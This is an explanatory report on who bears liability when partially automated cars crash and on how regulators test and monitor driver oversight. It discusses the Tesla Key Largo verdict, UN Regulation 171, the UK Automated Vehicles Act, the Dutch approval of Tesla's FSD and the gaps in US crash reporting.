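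In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was $42.6 million. McGee wasn't a defendant in this trial because the plaintiffs had sued him separately and settled (Fortune (2025)). The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

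That October, according to Electrek, the judge sanctioned Tesla for deliberate violations after a researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs didn't exist. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed, and in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment or reduce the punitive damages.

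The punitive damages are the most vulnerable part of the judgment. Florida law reserves them for conduct comparable to manslaughter. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business law group supporting Tesla, points out that a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in a similar Autopilot case in 2025. Florida also generally caps them at three times the compensatory damages. If the cap is based only on Tesla's share of those damages, the $200 million award falls to about $128 million (3 × $42.6 million), but if it is based on the victims' full losses, the award is well under the cap. Tesla argues that the US Constitution limits the award further, to no more than its share of the compensatory damages.

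The division of fault is easier to defend. McGee had time to react, knew his duty and was speeding, so he is a poor example of a moral crumple zone. Tesla had recorded his repeated misuse and kept giving him access to the system. But the jury didn't have to explain why it assigned Tesla 33% of the fault, so the verdict doesn't help much in predicting how another jury would divide it.

Whether the victims chose to use the system also matters. A jury cleared Tesla in an earlier trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot in which the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Benavides Leon and Angulo, by contrast, were bystanders who had neither chosen to use Autopilot nor agreed to supervise it.

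### Three legal answers

Under UN Regulation 171, the Level 2 driver is responsible throughout, but national courts decide who pays after a crash. A car can be defective even when its driver has a duty to supervise it. In Benavides, both sides accepted that McGee was responsible for supervising the car, but the jury still found Tesla partly at fault.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, if the government authorises a car as self-driving, the person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. A company designated as the "authorised self-driving entity" answers to the regulator for the car's behaviour. Under an earlier law, the car's insurer compensates the victims first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

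The car can issue a transition demand, the Act's term for a takeover request, which gives the user a set period to resume control. Once that period expires, the user loses their protection and can be prosecuted like any other driver, even if they haven't touched the wheel. The demand must meet the conditions of the car's authorisation, including giving the user enough time, and the car must be able to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

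This protection doesn't apply to Level 2 cars, because a car that needs continuous supervision is not self-driving under the Act. The Act does make it an offence to market such a car in a way that could make people think it drives itself.

A third approach is to hold the manufacturer responsible if the driver had too little time to react. Koopman argues that a system has a design defect if it does something an ordinary driver can't reasonably correct, such as swerving suddenly. Koopman and the law professor William Widen have proposed a grace period of at least ten seconds after a takeover request before liability can pass to the driver.

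The table applies these approaches to the glare case.

| | Level 2, glare undetected | Level 3, glare undetected | Level 3, driver ignores a takeover request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 171 | The driver is responsible for supervising | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| UK Act | The driver has no special protection | The user can't be prosecuted for the driving | The user loses protection when the period expires |
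| Manufacturer answers if there was too little time | The manufacturer, if an attentive driver couldn't have reacted | The manufacturer | The driver, if the request allowed enough time |

The third approach is the fairest for Level 2, but it needs a rule for when the driver's time to respond starts. When a system fails silently, there is no takeover request to mark that moment. Starting from when the hazard becomes visible is a problem because a driver can see a stationary car and reasonably expect the system to brake for it.

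Suppose the system normally brakes at 5 metres per second squared. From 30 metres per second, it starts braking 90 metres before a stationary car. Hard braking by the driver takes 56 metres, so a driver who waits to see whether the system brakes has only 34 metres, or 1.1 seconds, in which to react. That is about half the average Level 2 takeover time. To be safe, the driver would always have to brake before the system normally does, which would defeat much of the purpose of having it. A court should therefore ask when an attentive driver could have known that the system wasn't going to act, and allow the time that nearly all attentive drivers need, not just the average.

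### The case for holding the driver responsible

Drivers can take precautions that no manufacturer can take for them, such as putting the phone away, getting enough sleep and declining to use the system on an unsuitable road. If they expect someone else to pay for their mistakes, they have less reason to take care. They also chose to switch the system on, usually after reading a warning that they must supervise it.

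Manufacturers add that liability could discourage them from offering safety features. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, argues that the verdict punishes a company for providing one useful technology without providing several more. It points out that each addition has drawbacks. For instance, emergency braking for objects outside the lane could cause more false braking and rear-end collisions.

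A company pays when its system contributes to a death but earns nothing when the system saves a pedestrian, so very broad liability could keep a beneficial feature off the market. This is a strong argument against holding manufacturers liable for every crash, and a good reason to judge a 2019 car by what was feasible in 2019, as Florida law requires.

The argument about incentives is weaker. The threat of prosecution may persuade a driver to put down a phone, but it can't make anyone brake within an eighth of a second. It also does little to prevent the gradual loss of attention that comes with supervising a reliable system. Drivers already have a strong reason to watch the road, because a crash could kill them. And choosing to use the system justifies holding drivers responsible only for risks they could have understood.

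### The case for shifting responsibility to the manufacturer

The manufacturer decides which sensors the car has, where the system works and how long a lockout lasts. It also knows far more about failures than any one driver does. If glare defeats the camera once in 100,000 hours, someone who drives 400 hours a year would encounter this about once in 250 years, while a manufacturer with a million such cars on the road would see about 4,000 cases a year. The manufacturer can fix all of those cars with a software update or a recall, whereas a driver can only drive their own car more carefully.

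Htin applies two ideas from legal theory to AI systems. One is that whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply should be liable. The other is the Learned Hand formula, named after an American judge, which treats a party as negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

Suppose undetected glare causes a serious crash in 1 of 20,000 cars over their lifetimes, with an average loss of $5 million. The expected loss is $250 per car. If software that slows the car in low sun costs $20 per car and prevents half of these crashes, it saves $125, so leaving it out is negligent. If an extra radar costs $300 per car and prevents 90% of them, it saves $225, so leaving it out is not negligent on these figures. Under strict liability, a manufacturer may have to pay for a defective product even if it took reasonable care, although the victim still has to prove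 the defect.

Htin prefers negligence to strict liability, which could discourage innovation and fits poorly with software that changes after sale. But he would presume that a developer was negligent if its system caused harm that nobody could explain, unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised safety standard. This presumption would make victims less likely to go without compensation because of a responsibility gap. But the exception might let manufacturers escape liability too easily, because following a general standard doesn't show that a particular camera works in low sun.

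Holding the manufacturer partly responsible doesn't excuse a careless driver. A court has to divide compensation into shares that add up to 100%, but the manufacturer's blame doesn't reduce the driver's. Tesla's failure to restrict McGee's use of Autopilot didn't make his decision to reach for his phone any less reckless.

### The facts that would decide

Responsibility depends mainly on whether an attentive person could have prevented the crash. If not, the driver's inattention made no difference, and what matters is whether the manufacturer could have done better. If so, the driver bears some responsibility, and the manufacturer's share depends on what it knew about such failures and what it could reasonably have done about them.

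| | Glare case | Tempe | Key Largo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could an attentive person have prevented it? | No, if the sun hid the stationary car until 60 metres | Probably, or at least made it less severe | Yes, with about 11 seconds to react |
| What did the company know? | Depends on its low-sun tests | Its cars needed constant supervision, and it had video of its operators | It had locked the driver out 23 times |
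| What could it have done? | Slow the car in low sun | Keep a second operator and review the video | Impose longer lockouts and restrict Autopilot to suitable roads |
| Who should answer? | The manufacturer, if it knew or should have known | Both | Both, and mainly the driver |

When investigators attribute a crash to inattention, Koopman suggests also asking whether the car detected that the driver wasn't paying attention and whether it then reduced the risk. In Key Largo, Autopilot had repeatedly detected McGee's inattention, but Tesla had designed it so that he could quickly switch it back on.

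The manufacturer holds most of this evidence, such as how often the same camera has failed in other cars. New EU product-liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, partly address this. If a product is so complex that victims would find it excessively difficult to prove that it was defective or that the defect played a role in the harm, they may only have to show that this was likely. The manufacturer then has to rebut the presumption. Courts elsewhere should at least require manufacturers to hand over crash data and relevant test results promptly. A manufacturer that withholds them shouldn't benefit from the resulting uncertainty about whether the driver could have prevented the crash.

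## How is human oversight tested before and after approval?

Before a country approves a car, its regulator needs evidence that drivers will notice failures and respond in time. This evidence is hard to get because dangerous failures are rare, and people who expect a failure respond differently from people who don't. After approval, real failures on the road provide better evidence, but crash reports leave out failures that drivers handled without crashing.

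### Four ways to test a driver

In a driving simulator, researchers can stage any failure and repeat it exactly for each participant. Nobody gets hurt, but participants know they are safe, and the simulator only roughly reproduces the forces of driving. Ordinary screens are also far dimmer than the sun, so in the glare case a simulator can wash out the image of the road but can't dazzle the driver.

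On a test track, participants feel a real car's brakes and steering. Researchers can use soft obstacles, such as the inflatable car described earlier, and a safety driver with a second brake pedal can sit beside the participant. But a track has little traffic, and participants may trust the researchers to keep them safe.

In a hidden-driver study, often called a "Wizard of Oz" study, the participant sits in a car that seems to drive itself while a researcher secretly drives it. Sonia Baltodano and colleagues at Stanford described a version in 2015 with a partition between the driver and the participant. The method lets researchers study reactions to a system that nobody has built yet. However, a human driver can't repeat a manoeuvre as exactly as software can, and can't safely stage a serious failure on a public road.

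A public-road trial has real traffic and weather and can last for months, but researchers mostly have to wait for failures to happen. Suppose glare causes a camera to fail an average of once in 100,000 hours of driving. A trial lasting 30,000 hours would have about a 74% chance (e^−0.3) of including no such failures.

| Method | Realism | Safety | Ability to stage rare failures |
|---|---|---|---|
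| Simulator | Lowest, with no real danger | Highest | Almost any failure, repeated exactly |
| Test track | Real car, artificial traffic | Good, with soft obstacles and a safety driver | Many failures, a few at a time |
| Hidden driver | Real car and often real traffic, imitation automation | Depends on the hidden driver | Mild failures on the road, more on a track |
| Public-road trial | Highest | Lowest, because other people are exposed | Very few |

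Manufacturers need several of these methods. They can use a simulator to find the failures that drivers handle worst, a track to test those failures under real physical forces, and a road trial to see how people behave once they are used to the system.

### Triggering a failure on purpose

In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause a failure and observe how the car and the driver respond. They can cut the power to a steering motor, freeze a radar reading or delay a message between two computers. They usually do this thousands of times in software and on a test bench before they put a person in the car.

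A track version of the glare case could work as follows:

1. Engineers insert a program between the forward camera and the driving software that can replace the real image with a washed-out one.
2. A participant supervises the car for 40 uneventful minutes without knowing that a failure is coming.
3. As the car enters the bend, the program washes out the image. A separate safety system still receives the real one and can stop the car.
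4. The engineers record when the car detects the problem and alerts the driver, when the driver looks up and first brakes or steers, and how close the car comes to an obstacle or lane marking.
5. They repeat the test on other participants with the alert disabled, which reproduces a silent failure.

Tests have to cover the car and the driver together because the outcome depends on both. Suppose the car detects 90% of failures, and 99% of drivers cope after an alert but 72% cope without one. The 72% is about the share of drivers who avoided the object in the track experiment described earlier. Overall, drivers would cope with 96.3% of failures (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.72). If the car detected 99% of failures, this would rise to 98.7%. If better training instead raised the share who cope without an alert from 72% to 80%, it would rise to only 97.1%.

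Fault injection can test only the failures that somebody has thought of. An artificial white image is also an imperfect imitation of glare, because real glare may hide one car while leaving most of the picture clear.

### What 20 successful drivers prove

Controllability is the probability that the people involved can avoid harm once a hazard has occurred. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard, sorts hazards into three categories by the share of drivers who can usually avoid harm: at least 99%, between 90% and 99%, or less than 90%. For the most severe and frequent hazards, moving from the least controllable category to the most controllable reduces the required rigour of development by two of the standard's four levels. A manufacturer can therefore save a lot of work by showing that almost all drivers can usually avoid harm.

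This approach suits a car whose driver is already steering. Monkhouse (2022) argues in *Conceptualising Automated Driving Shared Control Hazard Causes* that automation makes it harder to rely on human control as a main defence against hazards, so engineers need to re-examine controllability when a person and a system share the driving.

Suppose researchers test 20 drivers and all 20 cope. If the true share of drivers who would cope is p, the chance that all 20 cope is p²⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives p = 0.05^(1/20), or 0.861. The researchers can therefore be 95% confident only that at least about 86% of drivers would cope.

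| Drivers tested, all successful | Share who would cope, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | At least 86% |
| 29 | At least 90% |
| 59 | At least 95% |
| 299 | At least 99% |
| 2,995 | At least 99.9% |

Twenty successes out of 20 don't even establish that 90% of drivers can cope with a failure, although the guidance in ISO 26262 accepts them as support for the middle category. If one driver in ten can't cope, a test of 20 people still has a 12% chance of finding no problem (0.9²⁰). If one of the 20 fails, the lower confidence limit on the share of drivers who can cope falls from 86% to 78%.

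Small tests are still good at detecting large problems. If 72% of drivers can cope, the chance that all 20 drivers in a test do is less than 1 in 600. A manufacturer that ran such a test on the track experiment's scenario would almost certainly have found that drivers couldn't be relied on.

Showing that 99% of drivers can cope is much harder, because even a very good system may not get a perfect result. If 99.9% of drivers can cope, there is still a 26% chance that at least one of 299 will not. If only one does not, the researchers would need to test 473 drivers in total, with all the others coping. Even 99% may not be enough for a large fleet. If its cars had 100,000 such failures a year, drivers would fail to cope with 1,000 of them.

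Testing 20 people 15 times each isn't equivalent to testing 300 people, because after the first failure the participants know what can happen. In the pooled experiments described earlier, drivers took control a second faster the next time.

### Who takes part

These calculations assume that the participants are a random sample of the car's future users. Researchers often recruit students, local volunteers or the manufacturer's employees instead. Employees are convenient for testing a secret prototype, but they may know its weaknesses.

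Experience with the system probably affects how well drivers handle a failure more than most personal characteristics do. Suppose 99% of new users cope with a failure, but only 80% do after months of reliable assistance. If drivers on the road are split evenly between the two groups, 89.5% of them would cope. A study that recruited only new users would estimate about 99%, even if it tested thousands of people.

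Participants must consent to an experiment, so they know someone is watching them. Researchers can still hide the purpose, for example by saying the study is about comfort, provided an ethics board agrees and they explain the deception afterwards. A failure can surprise each participant only once, which makes good studies expensive. But if researchers ask drivers to "be ready for anything", they measure how drivers react to a failure they expect rather than to a surprise.

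### Regulation 171's three pillars

UN Regulation 171 combines an audit, physical tests and monitoring after the car goes on sale.

In the audit, the approval authority examines the manufacturer's safety documents, including its analysis of what happens with and without faults. The manufacturer must explain how the system stays controllable, for instance by limiting its steering force, and must account for drivers' reaction times. UNECE's clause on controllability doesn't specify what share of drivers must succeed.

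The physical tests take place on a track and on public roads. Manufacturers may add computer simulations if they can show the simulations are credible. No set of tests can cover every road, so UNECE relies on the audit and monitoring to reduce uncertainty about untested situations.

Monitoring starts with crash reports. The manufacturer must notify the authority as soon as practical after learning of a crash that injured someone badly enough to need medical help, or that set off an airbag or similar device. This applies if the system was on during the crash or in the five seconds before it. The manufacturer then investigates whether the system contributed. If it probably did, the manufacturer must tell the authority about any planned design changes. If a remedy is needed, the authority must inform its counterparts in other countries.

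At least once a year, the manufacturer must also report:

- the number of cars with the system and the distance they drove with it active
- how often the system stopped the car because the driver didn't respond
- how often the system switched itself off because of a failure, a system boundary or another reason
- the share of distance driven with a driver-set speed limit above the one the system had detected

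These figures are useful because they relate failures to distance driven. But the list leaves out how often drivers had to correct the system, which is the most direct evidence of whether oversight works. The authority can request more data only if the manufacturer agrees. Manufacturers also collect most of the evidence for all three pillars, so the authority needs the staff and expertise to check it.

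### The regulation for automated driving systems

The UN has also been preparing a broader regulation for automated driving systems, which would cover much more than the motorway lane keeping in Regulation 157. The responsible UN forum planned to vote on it in June 2026. If the forum adopted it then, the regulation would probably become binding around the start of 2027.

The draft follows guidelines that the forum published in 2024. A manufacturer would have to present a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe, with evidence for each claim. Authorities would audit the manufacturer's safety management and check its claims in track and road tests. The manufacturer would also report on how the cars perform in service.

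Where the system relies on someone to take over, the manufacturer's evidence would also have to show that this person can tell which mode is active, understands their role and gets enough time to respond. If nobody responds, the system would have to reach a minimal risk condition, such as a safe stop, by itself. This would be required even if most people in an experiment took over promptly.

### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

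On 10 April 2026, the Netherlands became the first European country to approve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the European version of the Level 2 system under investigation in the United States. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, had tested it for 18 months. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, including in cities, but must watch the road. RDW says sensors check whether drivers' eyes are on the road and their hands are free to take over, and the system temporarily locks out drivers who are persistently inattentive.

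Tesla's system didn't fit the existing rules. Traficom, Finland's transport agency, explains that authorities could already approve hands-off driving on motorways, but systems on other roads required hands on the wheel. Tesla's system could also adapt its speed to other traffic instead of following a set limit. It let drivers choose a standing margin of up to 50% above the speed limit, although the original Regulation 171 forbids any default margin.

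RDW therefore used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law, an exemption for new technology that doesn't comply with existing rules but is at least as safe. The approval was provisional and initially applied only in the Netherlands. Other countries could recognise it, but approval throughout the EU required a vote.

In June, RDW described its evidence in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. Its staff carried out more than 1,000 test runs over more than 3,000 hours, on tracks and public roads and in extreme weather. They also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe, and compared test cars using it with recent Teslas that met European safety rules but didn't have it. RDW's data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

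The testing is extensive, and the comparison group is sensible because recent European cars already have automatic emergency braking. But the explanation leaves out the results of the comparison and who drove the test cars. Trained test drivers would probably supervise the system better than ordinary owners, which could make it look safer than it is.

A rare failure may not occur even in 1.8 million kilometres of driving. At an average of 60 km/h, that distance takes 30,000 hours, the same length as the hypothetical road trial that had a 74% chance of missing the glare failure. RDW mentions extreme weather but not low sun, so its explanation doesn't show whether the system would detect that failure.

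The full safety review is not public. Popa reports that RDW sealed it at Tesla's request. RDW says it is limited in what it can disclose because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during approval. This may justify withholding software details, but it is hard to see why the number of drivers tested, or how many responded in time, should be a trade secret.

### Other countries follow

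Lithuania was the first country to recognise the Dutch approval of Tesla's FSD, followed by Estonia, according to ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026). Slovenia became the sixth EU country to allow the system and did so without testing it, according to The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla’s FSD*. Finland joined in November (Euronews' *Finland approves Tesla assisted driving cars ahead of EU vote* (2026)), and Italy is the most populous country to have begun a rollout. By December, the Netherlands and 11 other EU countries had authorised the system, according to NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026).

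EU law allows this kind of recognition, and repeating the same tests in 27 countries would be wasteful. But recognition without new tests adds no independent evidence, so if RDW overlooked something, the other countries may have too.

In June, Reuters reported that Tesla had given Dutch and Swedish regulators safety statistics that ten of the 11 researchers it consulted considered misleading. The statistics included claims that the system was up to ten times safer than human drivers and could have saved 32,000 lives. The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, told parliament that these figures "played no part in the RDW's positive assessment" and refused to pause the approval (Gore-Langton, *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*, 2026). RDW, the Dutch regulator, denied that Tesla had misled it. It had used other Tesla data but said it had also done its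 own tests (NL Times, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*, 2026).

RDW also pointed out that by mid-June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with no "relevant incidents". This is encouraging, but it averages only about 600 kilometres per car. Dutch roads have roughly one death per 200 million vehicle-kilometres, so 24 million kilometres would normally produce about 0.12 deaths. To be 95% confident that the system was no worse than this average, RDW would need about 600 million kilometres without a death.

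RDW repeated in December that no relevant incident had required it to intervene. NodoZone notes that the system may still have made mistakes, and that RDW gave no figures for how often drivers had to take over.

### ETSC's objections

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) argued against a quick EU approval in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026). In June, it also urged national ministers not to recognise the Dutch approval until there was meaningful safety evidence from Dutch roads (ETSC, 2026). The table compares ETSC's main objections with the Dutch authorities' replies.

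| Objection | Dutch reply | What remains unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| No public evidence shows a benefit beyond the crash-avoidance systems that EU cars already need | RDW compared test cars with recent Teslas that lacked the system | The results of the comparison |
| US regulators are investigating whether the system runs red lights and fails to warn of impaired cameras | European and US software versions are not comparable | Whether the European version has the same weaknesses |
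| Drivers may rely on the system too much after weeks or months | Strict driver monitoring makes it at least as safe as other assistance systems | How attentive drivers are after long use |
| Europe has no independent body to investigate crashes involving these systems | RDW receives monthly reports, instead of the usual yearly ones, and can take action | Who would check RDW's own judgement |

The US investigation of the degradation monitor (EA26002) is good reason to run the same test in Europe, because the US and European versions both rely on cameras and a supervising driver. RDW is right, though, that a US crash rate can't simply be applied to European cars. It has also softened its claim about driver monitoring. In April it said monitoring made Tesla's system safer than other driver-assistance systems, and in June it said the system was at least as safe.

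ETSC also objects to how the EU will decide. A committee of national representatives, the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles, votes in private. If it approves the exemption, Article 40 of the same law requires the European Commission to start adapting the general rules. In ETSC's view, a vote on one company's product would therefore become a major decision about hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads. ETSC wants a public debate first, and reports that Britain and Japan have suggested pausing the UN's work on assisted driving.

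ETSC's strongest argument is about secrecy. Its request to wait for safety data from Dutch roads is harder to satisfy, because measuring how often rare crashes happen takes hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving. Regulators could get useful evidence sooner from driver corrections and from track tests in which drivers don't expect the failure.

### The November changes and the December vote

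Tesla has responded to European critics mainly by changing the product. On 3 November, RDW approved changes that Tesla had requested, including a cut in the maximum speed margin from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The margin now resets to zero each time the car starts, and other speed-related features are off by default, according to the Chinese news report *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (凤凰网, 2026). RDW concluded that the changes had no adverse effects and didn't require a new approval document.

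The lower margin matters most in cities. Where the limit is 50 km/h, a car could previously travel at up to 75 km/h and can now travel at up to 55 km/h. A driver who takes the average Level 2 takeover time of 2.14 seconds and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 88 metres to stop from 75 km/h and 56 metres from 55 km/h.

Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. RDW says the company did this voluntarily, but Germany had made its support conditional on the new name and the 10% margin. Drivers must now hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h, and the car warns inattentive drivers earlier (Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*). These are worthwhile improvements, but none affects whether the cameras can detect glare.

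The EU committee has discussed Tesla's self-driving system at two meetings without voting. It may vote at its next meeting, which it postponed from 1 December to 15 December 2026, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). Approval requires votes from at least 15 of the 27 member countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

On 4 December, France's transport minister announced that the country would vote in favour of authorising Tesla's assisted driving system at EU level. France had been among the most prominent critics of the system's speed and driver monitoring, and has asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the rollout there, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). If Germany and the 12 countries that have authorised the system also vote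 yes, 14 countries will be in favour, one short of the minimum. Sweden indicated in June that it might vote against because of how the system handles speed limits (ETSC).

Elon Musk said on 3 December that he expected approval that month. If the committee rejects the exemption, the existing national approvals will expire after six months, according to Jakobi. Tesla would then have to withdraw or change the system in cars whose owners were used to it.

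### What US crash reports leave out

The United States has no approval stage, so its regulator, NHTSA, depends more on evidence from vehicles already on the road. Since 2021, a federal order has required manufacturers to report certain crashes involving Level 2 and automated driving systems to the agency. The reports have helped NHTSA find patterns and open investigations, but they are a poor measure of how safe a system is.

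Manufacturers can ask NHTSA to keep parts of a report confidential. Tesla withheld key fields about the two freeway stops, so outsiders can't tell whether an update fixed the problem or whether the driver was using the system where it was designed to work.

The reports also don't include how far cars drove with the system active, so crash counts alone don't show which system crashes more often. Suppose one manufacturer reports 100 crashes over 1 billion miles driven with its system, and another reports ten over 20 million. The first had one crash per 10 million miles and the second had one per 2 million. Even these rates could mislead if one system worked only on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile.

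Differences in reporting add to the problem. Manufacturers have to report only the crashes they know about. A company whose cars transmit data automatically will learn of more crashes than one that relies on customers to call, so the company with better records can look more dangerous.

| | US federal order | UN Regulation 171 |
|---|---|---|
| When a Level 2 crash can count | The system was active within 30 seconds before impact | The system was on at impact or within the previous 5 seconds |
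| Who receives the report | NHTSA, which publishes part of it | The approval authority |
| Distance driven with the system | Not included | Reported at least yearly |
| Crashes that drivers prevented | Not counted | Not counted |

The last omission matters most for judging oversight. Suppose one system makes a dangerous error every 10,000 kilometres and its drivers catch 99.9% of them, while another makes one every million kilometres and its drivers catch 90%. Both have the same crash rate, one every 10 million kilometres. Without the drivers, the first would crash 1,000 times as often and the second only ten times as often. A regulator deciding whether to let drivers take their hands off the wheel needs to know which of the two a system resembles.

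Researchers can estimate how many crashes drivers prevent by simulating what would have happened if they had not taken over. In 2020, Matthew Schwall and colleagues at Waymo published such an analysis of 6.1 million miles of automated driving, most of it with a trained person ready to intervene. They counted 18 actual collisions or minor contacts and another 29 in the simulations.

Regulators could require a similar analysis for Level 2 cars. Manufacturers would first have to pick out the interventions that might have prevented a crash, because drivers often intervene for convenience. The simulations would also depend on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted, but even a rough count of prevented crashes would distinguish the two systems in the example above.
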